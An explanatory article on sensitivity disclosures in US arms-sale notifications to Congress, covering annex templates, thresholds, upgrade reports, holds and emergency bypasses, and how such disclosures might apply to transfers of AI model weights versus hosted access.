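# Sensitivity disclosures for transfers of dual-use technology, and their use for AI models

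## What is a sensitivity disclosure?

A sensitivity disclosure is a standardized document that describes a technology's hazards to an overseer before someone transfers the technology. US law requires such documents for large arms sales abroad, certain nuclear exports and shipments of dangerous pathogens between laboratories. The forms and the officials who read them differ a good deal. The common worry is that a technology useful to its recipient could do harm in other hands and would be hard for the sender to take back.

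A radar sale provides an ordinary example of a sensitivity disclosure. On 4 February 2025 the US government notified Congress that it proposed to sell Egypt AN/TPS-78 long-range radars, with supporting equipment and services, for $304 million, funded by American military aid. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, published the full unclassified text eleven months later as *Arms Sales Notification* (2026). In a short annex on the sensitivity of the technology, the Defense Department warned that a technologically advanced adversary who learned the details of the hardware and software could use them to develop countermeasures or build something similar. The department also assured Congress that Egypt could protect the technology about as well as the US government does. The annex covers two add-on devices, an encryption unit that helps tell friendly aircraft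 from hostile ones and a military GPS receiver, but not the radar itself.

### Transfers and overseers

A transfer is any act that gives a new holder or user the technology. Licensing a design, training a foreign crew or letting someone operate a system over a network can transfer as much as shipping equipment does. Egypt's package included training, software and engineering support as well as radars. In a much larger sale, a $4.5 billion missile-defence radar for the United Arab Emirates, four US officials and ten contractors would spend three years in the country helping to build and integrate the system (Federal Register, 2026). They would presumably pass on some of what they know.

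Dual-use technology has civilian uses and also military or otherwise harmful ones. For example, a phone and a missile can find their position using the same satellites, and the receivers in the Egyptian package differ from a phone's chiefly in that they can read the encrypted military signal. Uranium enrichment, anthrax bacteria and capable AI models are also dual-use in this broad sense. In US export law, the term has a narrower meaning that excludes weapons, such as a radar built for an air force. Weapons fall under the Arms Export Control Act, while dual-use goods fall under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department administers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the 2018 act as the department's main authority on export controls.

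The overseer is the body that reads the disclosure and can act on it, whether a legislature, a licensing agency or a safety regulator. Its power depends largely on what happens if it does nothing, for example because it is too overworked to read the disclosure. A notification is notice given before a transfer, which may go ahead unless the overseer stops it. A licence is permission without which the transfer is unlawful, so the transfer cannot legally go ahead until the overseer acts.

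The President must notify Congress in writing before the US government formally offers a large arms sale of its own, under the Arms Export Control Act (U.S. Code, *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports*). Congress then has 30 calendar days to enact a joint resolution forbidding the sale, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel or New Zealand. The President can waive the review period by declaring an emergency, as the administration did for the Emirati radar in March 2026, during the war with Iran (Military Times, 2026). Congress still received the document, including the annex, but had no waiting period in which to stop the sale.

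A certification is an official's formal statement that a required condition holds. The term "notification" refers instead to when the overseer learns of the transfer and what the overseer can do next. One document can be both. For example, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon agency that administers these sales, announced the radar deal in *Egypt* (2025) and reported that it had delivered "the required certification notifying Congress".

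Disclosures for arms sales go to the Speaker of the House, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The chairman in 2019, James Risch, placed notices in the Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notification* (2019) so that the whole Senate could see them. In the nuclear system, the President and Congress read an assessment of each proposed cooperation agreement with another country, while the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review individual exports. In the biological system, disclosures go to the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the program together, and it must approve each transfer of a listed pathogen or toxin in advance.

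### Five questions

Whatever the technology, an overseer who has to decide whether to let it go needs answers to the same five questions:

1. What is changing hands?
2. What could the wrong holder do with it?
3. How well will the recipient protect it?
4. Why transfer it anyway?
5. What happens if the technology or the recipient changes?

How dangerous a technology is and how well its holder protects it are separate questions. Careful handling can make a very dangerous technology tolerable, and even a modest hazard can become serious if the holder is careless. The wrong holder may be someone other than the recipient, such as a thief, a contractor who also works for someone else, or a government that comes to power after the deal is signed.

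The Egyptian file answers some of these questions much better than others. It lists the goods by model number but doesn't give the number of radars. On misuse, it includes only a stock sentence from a DSCA template, which would fit almost any weapon with electronics.

The Act requires the President to justify in detail why the sale is necessary *in view of* the technology's sensitivity. Read literally, this means weighing the sale's risk against its benefit. The department's justification for the radars was that they would help a friendly country detect threats from the air without altering the region's basic military balance. The annex only refers back to that justification, and nothing in the unclassified text weighs the risk against the benefit.

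Change is the easiest of the five to forget, because a disclosure describes a technology as it is on one day, but the recipient may keep the technology for decades. The arms-sale rules partly address this. If an upgrade makes the equipment more sensitive or more capable than the original certification described, the President must report the upgrade to the two foreign-affairs committees at least 45 days before delivery. This duty covers deliveries for ten years after the certification. In March 2026, for instance, the administration notified Congress of additions to an earlier helicopter package for the Emirates, including two more Chinooks and a classified software update for a missile-warning system. The additions raised the estimated value from $1.32 billion to $2.72 billion. The Federal Register notice addresses their sensitivity only by referring to the statement in the original notification.

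That upgrade rule covers only the equipment. A coup in the buyer's country or the discovery of a spy in its air force does not by itself require a new report under the rule, although either could affect the risk far more than an upgrade such as a new radio.

### Facts, judgments and promises

A disclosure mixes statements of different kinds, and an overseer who checks them all in the same way will check some of them badly.

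Facts are statements that someone with access to the records or the hardware can readily confirm or disprove. Two examples are that the highest classification of anything in the Egyptian package is SECRET and that the GPS receivers can use the encrypted signal.

An inspection cannot settle a judgment about whether a sale alters the military balance in the Middle East, or what a clever adversary could build after taking a radar apart. The overseer can only ask who made the judgment, what evidence that person had, and whether another qualified person would reach the same view. The Act gives Congress some means of asking. If a committee requests it, the President must supply the Secretary of State's evaluation of whether the sale would contribute to an arms race, support terrorism or make conflict more likely. The Secretary prepares this evaluation in consultation with the Secretary of Defense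 and the head of intelligence. The committee can also request an analysis of how the sale would affect the relative military strength of countries in the region. DSCA instructs drafters to confirm that its suggested sentences are true and to leave out any that are not. This instruction is useful for a sentence about a classification level, but much less useful for a forecast.

Promises concern future conduct. A recipient may promise to guard the technology and not pass it on, or a sender may promise to report later upgrades. An overseer cannot verify a promise when it is made, but can check how well the party kept earlier promises, arrange inspections after delivery, and set the penalty for a breach in advance.

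The sentence about Egypt's ability to protect the radar technology is an American judgment about what Egypt can do, though it could easily be mistaken for a commitment by Egypt. Egypt makes no commitments in the annex; a buyer makes them in the sale agreement. The sentence also begins "A determination has been made", which omits who made it and on what evidence. A reader would need to know both to test the judgment.

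### AI models as something to transfer

Whether a sensitivity disclosure could govern AI models became a practical question on 12 June 2026, when the US government sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). But it had still not published its later framework for advanced models in October, so it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it rules out sharing them with foreign governments, as Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

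Answering the five questions for an AI model first requires knowing whether the recipient gets the model's weights or hosted access to it. Weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's design, make up a working model. They are computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and the user sends a request over the internet and gets back an answer.

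Copying a model's weights abroad is like delivering a radar along with the means to make more. The new holder can run the model in private, duplicate it, and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot see any of this or recall the copy. Protection then depends on the recipient's computer security and good faith, as it does when a foreign air force is given a secret receiver.

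Answering a foreign user's question transfers much less at a time than handing over a model's weights. The user receives and keeps a piece of text or code, which may be harmless or may be a working method of breaking into a computer. The provider keeps the model, so it can refuse the request, record it, close the account or quickly change the model. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study and counter jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards (the filters, refusals, monitoring and user checks that limit misuse). When the June order arrived, the company could comply by switching off both models for all its customers, but nobody can switch off weights that are already stored on someone else's disks.

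The location of the servers does not determine the kind of transfer. A provider may store model weights in a data centre it controls abroad. The weights then cross a border, but local users still have only hosted access.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Publishing the weights transfers them to everybody at once, so there is no particular recipient whose ability to protect the technology can be assessed. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the developer loses control at that point, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Requiring a licence to publish would also raise a legal problem that radar sales do not, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), would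 build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme whether or not they do.

Hosted access has a different weakness because the provider sees accounts but not the people using them. An arms-sale notification names one buyer, whereas Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Feldman reported in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a network of resellers illegally sells customers in China access to leading American models. Much of the protection for a hosted model therefore has to come from the provider, and an overseer would have to examine the provider's safeguards and its checks on users as closely as anything about the recipient country.

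## What does a US arms-sale notification say about the technology?

The annex on Egypt's radars exists because of one sentence in section 36(b)(1) of the Arms Export Control Act, which governs US government sales to other governments. Before the government issues a letter of offer, which becomes the contract once the buyer accepts it, the President must send Congress a numbered certification. According to OpenJurist's *22 USC 2776*, the certification names the buyer and the armed service or agency making the sale, describes the goods, and gives their price and quantity. It also reports any commission paid to win the deal and any known offset agreement, in which the seller promises work or investment in the buyer's country.

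Section 36 requires the certification to include an item, "classified if necessary, identifying the sensitivity of technology" in the goods, and a detailed justification of the sale in view of that sensitivity. It doesn't define sensitivity, so the officials who write the certification largely decide what to discuss under that heading. A committee can request up to 16 further kinds of information, including why the buyer needs the weapon, how it intends to use it and whether other countries sell something comparable. Availability elsewhere matters a good deal, because refusing to sell a radar protects little if another country sells one just as good, but the committee has to ask for that information.

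The duty is the President's, but an executive order delegates it to the Secretary of Defense, in consultation with the Secretary of State. The military service that manages the sale drafts the documents, DSCA checks them and the State Department approves them. DSCA's *Policy Memorandum 26-60* (2026) gave State the job of sending them to Congress, which DSCA used to do. The drafting service may well use the same weapon itself, which gives it a reason to guard the technology, but all these officials belong to the administration proposing the sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) points out that the President submits a proposal only after deciding to go ahead with it.

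When Congress began requiring notice of large arms sales in 1974, it did not ask about technology. It added the sensitivity item in October 1979, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, which don't give a reason. The same section of the 1979 act required the President to review how the government decided whether to transfer sensitive weapons technology, and to report by February 1980 with any improvements needed. This suggests that Congress doubted the executive branch's internal process and wanted to see some of its results. Congress did not require a sale to be justified in view of the technology's sensitivity until 1985, when it also added the reports on later upgrades.

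### Thresholds and waiting periods

A sale needs a notification if its price reaches a threshold, which depends on the buyer. The table gives the current thresholds and the higher ones that Ryan Zinke, a Montana congressman, proposed in June 2026 in an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the text of the annual defense bill. Major defense equipment is a legal category for weapons that cost a lot to develop or produce. The allies in the table are the NATO members and the five other countries whose sales have a 15-day review period instead of a 30-day one.

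| Type of sale | Most countries, in force | Most countries, proposed | Allies, in force | Allies, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major defense equipment | $14 million | $30 million | $25 million | $55 million |
| Any articles or services | $50 million | $105 million | $100 million | $205 million |
| Design and construction | $200 million | $410 million | $300 million | $615 million |

The existing figures were still law in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated its account. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 27 to 23 in July 2025 for a bill to raise them (Shetty, 2025, *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*). Zinke's version would also roughly double the development and production costs at which a weapon counts as major defense equipment, so fewer weapons would count. The defence bill was not yet law in late July 2026. The House had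 passed its version and, according to MeriTalk, the Senate was stalled on its own.

There is a decent case for raising the thresholds. Congress set the general ones for equipment and services in 1981, and consumer prices have more than tripled since, so the proposed $30 million would be worth less than $14 million was then. But the thresholds for allies date from 2002, and the proposed increases to those would go well beyond inflation. Colby Goodman of Transparency International U.S., whom Shetty quotes, called the committee's bill one of the largest rollbacks of congressional arms-sale oversight in 50 years. Goodman also doubted that it would speed up sales, because most of the delay arises inside the executive branch.

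On 16 July 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a sale to Greece of a package of Switchblades, small drones that circle until the operator picks a target and then dive into it. The notice, which the Congressional Record printed six days later, values the whole package at $80.1 million and the major defense equipment at $32.1 million, which exceeds the present allied threshold of $25 million. Under Zinke's figures the sale would need no notification, and the law would not entitle Congress to an annex on the drones.

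An order's price doesn't reliably show how hazardous the technology is. A small order for a very sensitive device can fall below every threshold, while a large order for ordinary trucks needs a certification, even though its drafters would write "None" beside the sensitivity item.

The waiting periods run in calendar days and continue through a congressional recess. The relevant committees usually learn of a sale earlier, because since 2012 the State Department has sent them an informal notice 20 to 40 days before the formal one so that members can raise concerns privately. Because Greece belongs to NATO, Congress had 15 days from 16 July to pass a resolution against the drone sale. Senator Risch's introduction in the Record gives the period as 30 days, apparently because he uses the same introduction for every buyer.

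Some transfers to the closest allies need no notification. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* describes a provision ending the notification requirement for items covered by a licensing exemption for Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact.

### Commercial sales

A foreign government can also buy weapons directly from an American company, which then needs an export licence from the State Department. Section 36(c) requires the President to certify the larger of these sales to Congress before the department issues the licence. The price thresholds and waiting periods are the same, but certain firearms have an additional threshold of $1 million. In February 2026 the State Department (2026) published 49 letters to Congress about commercial licences in a single notice.

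The certification for a commercial sale gives the destination, the price, a description of the items and any offset agreement. It has no item on the technology's sensitivity, and the President doesn't have to justify the sale in view of the technology. A committee can get a description of the items' capabilities and an analysis of the arms-control effects only by asking for them.

The requirement can cover only part of a weapon system. Canada bought its MQ-9B drones, which are large remotely piloted aircraft, from the manufacturer and is buying Hellfire missiles, bomb-guidance kits and radars for them from the US government. The law therefore required a sensitivity statement for the missiles and radars but not for the drones. It is hard to see a security reason for this, since an adversary could presumably learn as much from a drone sold commercially as from one sold by the government.

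### The annex, paragraph by paragraph

DSCA gives drafters a template for the annex, *Notice of Proposed Issuance of Letter of Offer*, with five paragraphs.

The notification's account of the technology opens with a short description of the weapon and its use. Drafters write one such paragraph for each piece of major defense equipment and for anything else in the package that is sensitive or classified. The contents are facts that an engineer with access to the weapon could check. But the drafter chooses which facts to include, and can describe a missile's range and warhead at length without mentioning the component a foreign engineer would most like to see.

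The paragraph on classification states the highest classification level of anything in the package. This level is also a fact, although it rests on an earlier official's judgment of how much damage disclosure would do. It is a crude measure, because a large shipment of unclassified equipment with one SECRET radio gets the same label as a package in which nearly everything is SECRET.

Only the template's middle paragraph concerns harm. It is the stock warning about a technologically advanced adversary that appears in the Egyptian annex. The warning is a judgment, but it covers only the loss of the design. The template has no sentence about what the buyer might do with the weapon, or about thieves who only want to use it, such as a militia that could kill someone with a stolen drone without understanding its software.

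The paragraph on protection contains two judgments: that the buyer can provide "substantially the same degree of protection" as the US government, and that the sale is necessary for American foreign-policy and security objectives. For the second, the annex refers to a separate policy justification. The 1985 amendment called for a *detailed* justification in view of the technology's sensitivity, and the template meets this requirement in the annex with one prewritten sentence.

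The annex ends with a statement that the government has authorised every item for release and export to the buyer. This is a factual claim about whether the approvals exist, and none of the five paragraphs contains a promise.

### The review behind the protection finding

The finding that a buyer can protect American technology presumably rests mainly on foreign-disclosure review, in which the Pentagon decides whether another government may have its classified information. A foreign disclosure officer checks the package against the National Disclosure Policy, which governs the sharing of classified military information with other countries. All classified content in the package needs approval. If the policy would not ordinarily allow the release, the military service must obtain a written exception.

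Specialists review particular features of the weapon at the same time. The June 2026 memorandum, DSCA's guide to these steps, brings the rules together in one table. For example:

- Anti-tamper reviewers identify the information most worth protecting and approve a plan to stop someone extracting it from the hardware. Testing of those protections must succeed before the hardware leaves the country.
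- Encryption devices for countries outside NATO need approval in principle, and usually a more specific approval as well. NATO members need no special approval at this stage, because the policy assumes that allied forces must be able to communicate.
- For a military GPS receiver, the service confirms that the buyer is on a pre-approved list or gets written approval for the particular sale.
- The State Department must approve in writing the largest missiles and drones that an international missile-control arrangement covers.

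The larger of the two Switchblade models going to Greece has a military GPS receiver, so the Army would have had to check the list or obtain an approval. That check has a definite answer, but whether Greece protects secrets about as well as the United States is a much broader question, and the table includes no method for measuring it.

The service certifies the results in a cover memorandum, which a general, an admiral or a senior civilian should sign. Under DSCA's *Policy Memorandum 24-29* (2024), Congress does not receive this memorandum, the US embassy staff's assessment, or the endorsement that the regional military command should provide when a sale first introduces a technology to a country or region. The committees therefore formally receive only the conclusion, without the papers most likely to contain doubts about the buyer. They can ask for more, and some of it may reach them during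 the informal review.

Before June 2026, DSCA told the services to seek release approvals while preparing a notification. They must now finish many of the reviews first, although some approvals can still wait until just before the letter of offer. These include the National Security Agency's letter authorising the sale of encryption devices and the Space Force's letter for GPS receivers. In the last sentence of the annex, the government tells Congress that it has authorised everything for export, even though a required letter may not exist yet. DSCA changed the corresponding line in the cover memorandum, so that the service now certifies only that the items meet the release requirements in the table. But the Greek annex still had the old wording a month later.

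The House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary* lists a requirement for the Pentagon to improve its technology-transfer and foreign-disclosure procedures. The requirement appears next to measures for expediting arms transfers, so it is probably meant at least partly to make those procedures faster.

### Three notices compared

The Greek drones, the Egyptian radars and the additions to the Emirati helicopter package have little in common as weapons, so their notices ought to reflect any difference in hazard.

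| | Drones for Greece, July 2026 | Radars for Egypt, February 2025 | Helicopter additions for the Emirates, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $80.1 million | $304 million | Raised from $1.32 billion to $2.72 billion |
| Technology described in the sensitivity statement | Guidance, data link, encryption, flight software and warhead controls | An identification device and a GPS receiver, but not the radar | Nothing new; refers to the original statement |
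| Highest classification | SECRET | SECRET | Refers to the original statement |
| Harm if an adversary learns the details | Standard warning | Standard warning | Refers to the original statement |
| Buyer's ability to protect it | Standard finding, with "Greece" filled in | Standard finding, with "Egypt" filled in | Refers to the original statement |

For Greece, the drafters changed the standard warning only by dropping the word "weapon" before "system effectiveness". The finding about protection uses the template's exact wording, with the country's name filled in. The policy justifications for Greece and Egypt also both include the assurance that the sale won't alter the basic military balance in the region, though the two regions have different rivalries. A reader could not tell from these passages alone whether a sale was for a radar or an exploding drone.

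Nearly all the information in the Greek annex is in its first six paragraphs, which describe the drones. The smaller model is for use against people, and the larger one, which can fly for more than an hour, is for use against armour. Both encrypt their video and control signals, and a unique code ties each drone to its ground controller so that nobody else can take it over. The description is less useful for understanding what an enemy would gain from a captured drone than for understanding what the drones do, because the annex doesn't identify which features are hard to copy.

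Some of this description is also careless. A stray half-sentence about software ends the paragraph introducing the larger drone, and the same words appear where they belong two paragraphs later. The paragraph on how the larger drone's warhead works mistakenly refers to the smaller drone. These slips are minor, but they apparently got past the Army, DSCA and the State Department, which suggests nobody read the technical text very closely.

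The standard protection finding fits these drones particularly badly. A radar normally stays on a base that the buyer can guard, but a Switchblade is designed to fly at the enemy, and some will presumably fail to explode. Greek storerooms and background checks can't protect a drone that lands intact in enemy territory. Anti-tamper features might, but the annex doesn't mention any.

Stock wording does have advantages. Officials can clear a sentence once and reuse it without accidentally disclosing a secret, and a legislator who knows the template can skip to whatever is new. A standard sentence could also be informative if officials sometimes left it out, as the template tells them to when it isn't true. For example, an annex without the protection finding would be a serious warning. It is hard to tell from these three notices whether that ever happens, because none of them departs from the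 template in substance.

More detail may exist in classified form. Any senator can read a classified annex in the Foreign Relations Committee's office when the State Department's covering letter refers to one. The letter for Greece doesn't mention one, so the public annex is apparently all that Congress formally received about the drones' sensitivity.

### Reports on upgrades

A sale can change substantially between notification and delivery. Section 36(b)(5) requires the President to report upgrades at least 45 days before delivery. The requirement expressly covers upgrades to electronic devices that would improve a weapon's performance. Each report must describe the change, explain its significance and give a detailed justification.

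Congress's power over an upgrade depends on how much the upgrade costs. If the cost is below the price thresholds for an original sale, the President only has to report the upgrade. If it is at or above them, the President must submit a new certification, and the law treats the upgrade as a separate sale, with its own waiting period and chance for Congress to block it. A cheap software change that greatly improves a missile can get less scrutiny than an expensive order for more of the same missile.

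The paperwork doesn't always make clear which procedure applies. In July 2026 the State Department sent Congress an upgrade notice about the munitions for Canada's MQ-9B drones. It appears after the Greek notice in the Congressional Record. The covering letter cites the provision for a new certification, but the notice's heading cites the provision for a simple report.

An "upgrade" often involves no new technology, because DSCA counts additional major equipment, and any other change that takes a sale over its notified value, as an enhancement. DSCA also advises the services to notify Congress of the largest reasonable version of a sale at the start, to avoid having to notify it again. The original figures are therefore better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

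DSCA's upgrade template, *Report of Enhancement or Upgrade of Sensitivity of Technology or Capability*, has the drafter copy the opening paragraph of the original policy justification, then the text of every later amendment in order, and then list the new items. One notice from May in the Congressional Record (2026), for example, includes the description of a $55 million munitions package and then a September 2024 addition to it. This helps the reader by putting the history of the sale in one place. But for the detailed justification of the upgrade that the Act requires, the drafter also copies the original paragraph on how the sale benefits the United States. The benefit is typically that the sale strengthens a friendly country that is a force for stability, which could justify almost any upgrade for the same buyer.

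If the added items were already in the original notification, the drafter can refer to the earlier sensitivity statement, as in the Emirati helicopter notice. It is debatable whether the earlier statement should cover the classified software update for a missile-warning system in the same package. For items that are new to the sale, the template requires a new statement of what they do, how the buyer will use them and their highest classification. It does not require the warning about an adversary or the finding that the buyer can protect the technology. Under the June 2026 rules, a change to the sensitivity statement will generally lead to new release reviews inside the Pentagon, but the template has no place to report the reviews' findings to Congress.

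## Have arms-sale notifications changed what was sold?

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, the measure the Arms Export Control Act provides for doing so, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has had more success in changing sales. In 1986, for instance, President Reagan dropped shoulder-fired missiles from a Saudi order to try to save the rest of it. The procedure may also deter administrations from proposing sales that they expect Congress to fight, though this is hard to confirm because sales that were never proposed leave little evidence.

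The effect of the sensitivity annex is hard to separate from the effect of telling Congress about a sale at all. Many recorded objections concern what the buyer might do with the weapons, which the annex's standard wording doesn't cover.

### Blocking a sale

When Congress first required notice of large arms sales in 1974, it could block a sale by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but does not go to the President. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overrule an executive decision in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, because such a measure has legal force only if Congress sends it to the President to sign or veto. The same reasoning ruled out blocking arms sales by concurrent resolution, so Congress amended the arms-sale law in February 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Because the President has normally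 proposed the sale, opponents in practice need two-thirds of both chambers to block it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) counts 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions that members of Congress had introduced against arms sales by May 2022. These totals overstate how active Congress was. Senators introduced 61 of the concurrent resolutions, including some duplicates, on a single day in September 1976, and neither chamber passed any of those 61. Committees released only three of the 172. Only 25 of all the resolutions, concurrent and joint, concerned commercial sales.

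One joint resolution did become law, in 1985, and it led President Reagan to postpone a major sale to Jordan until at least early 1986. The Congressional Research Service counts this as a delay rather than a block.

The Senate's rules make it fairly easy to force a vote. If the Foreign Relations Committee hasn't reported on a resolution within ten days, a senator who favours it can move to take it from the committee, and the rules limit debate on the resolution itself to ten hours. In December 2020 the Senate rejected two such motions against sales to the United Arab Emirates, one on F-35 fighters and the other on armed drones. The Act has no equivalent for the House, where a resolution can stay in committee.

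### Changing a sale

The best evidence that Congress can improve the protection of a technology comes from Saudi Arabia's purchase of AWACS aircraft in 1981. An AWACS is a converted airliner with a large rotating radar, which its crew uses to track aircraft over a wide area and direct fighters towards them. The House voted 301 to 111 against the sale on 14 October. Two weeks later the Senate allowed it by 52 votes to 48, after Reagan had made written commitments. Because this was before *Chadha*, Reagan could not have vetoed a resolution blocking the sale, so three senators could have stopped it by changing sides.

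Reagan set out the commitments in a letter to Howard Baker, the Senate majority leader, on the day of the vote. Before delivering the aircraft, he would certify that the two governments had agreed on a security plan at least as strict as the American rules for similar equipment abroad. Americans could inspect the security arrangements throughout the aircraft's useful life. Both governments would have to consent before citizens of other countries could maintain the aircraft or the Saudis could fly them outside Saudi Arabia. In 1985 Congress passed a law requiring the President to certify that these commitments had been met before the aircraft could be delivered.

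These terms are much more useful than the sentence in today's annexes about a buyer's ability to protect technology. An inspector can check whether a security plan exists and whether foreign mechanics are working on the aircraft, and the certification was due before the United States handed over the planes. But the Senate won these terms in an unusually close public fight over one sale. The 1979 law already required a sensitivity item, which evidently had not been enough to satisfy the senators.

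The Saudi missile sale of 1986 was an early test of the new rule on joint resolutions. On 8 April Reagan proposed selling 1,700 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The Senate voted 73 to 22 to block the sale, and the House voted 356 to 62. Before *Chadha*, majorities in both houses would have been enough to block it.

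Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May but told Senate Majority Leader Robert Dole that the Stingers would come out of the package. When the Senate voted on 5 June, 66 senators supported overriding the veto, one short of the two-thirds needed, and the other missiles went to Saudi Arabia. The vote was so close that removing the Stingers probably saved the sale.

The Stingers were controversial largely because terrorists might get hold of them. One person can carry a Stinger and shoot down an airliner with it, a danger that the standard warning in today's annexes would not cover.

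Congress can also affect a sale by opposing American funding for it. In 2016 members objected to using American military aid to help Pakistan buy eight F-16 fighters. A resolution to prohibit the sale failed in the Senate, but the State Department told Pakistan to pay with its own funds. Pakistan did not accept the offer before it expired in May, so the sale fell through even though Congress had not voted to block it. Congress doesn't have this option when the buyer uses its own money, as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates usually do.

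### Holds and deterrence

Much of Congress's influence has come before the formal notification. In February 1976 the Defense Department promised the Senate preliminary, classified notice of sales, and the State Department's current informal review grew out of that practice. During the review, the chair or senior minority member of either foreign-affairs committee can place a hold on a sale, asking the administration not to proceed until it has dealt with an objection. The State Department has generally respected holds, though no law requires it to.

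A hold that the administration respects is in some ways more powerful than a disapproval resolution. One member of the minority party can obtain a delay that majorities of both chambers cannot impose over a veto. The member can also negotiate over a particular component or condition, whereas a resolution normally comes after the President has publicly committed to the sale. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* describes holds as one of the few practical ways Congress can intervene. Holds are confidential, partly to spare the buyer a public rebuke, so it is hard for outsiders to count the changes they produce.

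The best figures come from the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020). In late March 2019, members of Congress were holding up 16 sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, mainly because Saudi-led air strikes in Yemen had killed many civilians. They let other sales proceed, such as sales of air and missile defences, which the buyers were unlikely to use in Yemen. The holds therefore affected which weapons the two countries received and when, at least for a while.

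Deterrence in the stricter sense, where officials never propose a sale because they expect Congress to object, is much harder to show. The Congressional Research Service suggests only that strong opposition "may have dissuaded" Presidents from formally proposing some sales. The absence of successful resolutions doesn't settle the question, because Presidents might be avoiding sales that Congress would stop, or might not care about objections because Congress can't stop the sales.

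A recent sale suggests that any deterrent is now fairly weak. *Trump administration approves $24bn sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the administration approved the sale of dozens of the jets, although American intelligence officers were worried about Chinese espionage. The sale still had to go through congressional review, where it would probably meet opposition, according to *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* (Morganbesser, 2026). A sensitivity disclosure should address this kind of worry about espionage, but the worry did not stop the administration from proposing the sale.

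### Ways round the review

On 23 May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified that an emergency required the immediate sale of arms to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, citing threats from Iran. The certification covered 22 cases worth about $8.1 billion. Members of Congress had holds on 15 of them, six for more than a year. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of those. President Trump vetoed the three in July, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

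The State Department Office of Inspector General found that Pompeo had followed the Act's requirements, but it did not judge whether there had been an emergency, a term the Act doesn't define. The office also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians from the precision-guided munitions in the package. The details are in a classified annex, parts of which the department withheld from Congress.

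The department also blacked out some of the timeline in the public report. Engel, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent the full text to the committee's members (Engel, 2020). It shows that staff first suggested using the emergency power on 3 April, after Pompeo asked for ways to proceed with the sales. On 4 May Pompeo told them to finish the certification by 24 May. Staff therefore proposed the emergency about seven weeks before Pompeo declared it, which is longer than the waiting period it avoided, at most 30 days. Officials told the inspectors, however, that the final decision coincided with increased threats from Iran.

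The transfers were also slow. When the inspectors checked in late 2019, buyers had received everything due in only four of the 22 cases. Of the $3.9 billion in government-to-government sales, buyers had accepted the offer and paid the agreed funds for only $20 million worth. The department replied that the most critical commercial deliveries had followed almost immediately, and that the certification itself was perhaps the most important result because it showed American resolve to Iran and others.

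The department can approve sales below the notification thresholds without declaring an emergency. From January 2017 it approved 4,221 such transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, worth about $11.2 billion in total, more than the whole emergency package. The average transfer was worth about $2.7 million. Some included components of precision-guided munitions, at a time when members of Congress were holding up larger sales of similar items.

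The approvals were lawful, and the inspectors did not accuse the department of splitting orders to avoid notification. The department replied that it had never adjusted its smaller approvals to match "informal, non-binding" holds. A buyer whose large order is on hold may therefore still be able to buy some of the same technology in smaller lots, without any sensitivity statement going to Congress.

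Since 2025 the administration has also overridden holds by sending the formal notification without declaring an emergency. The Stimson Center describes two cases in 2025, one involving Israel and the other the Emirates. In early 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, got one hour's warning that the department would formally notify Congress of more than $6 billion in sales to Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026).

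The same thing happened with a sale to Turkey worth more than $700 million. In *Meeks Issues Statement on State Department Bypassing Congress*, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, Meeks complained that the department had for months refused to make a good-faith effort to brief him on the sale's implications. He was concerned partly about Turkey's Russian-made S-400 air-defence system, which American officials have long feared could gather information about their aircraft. The annex template doesn't cover a buyer's Russian equipment, so an informal review is one of the few places where a member could get answers about it.

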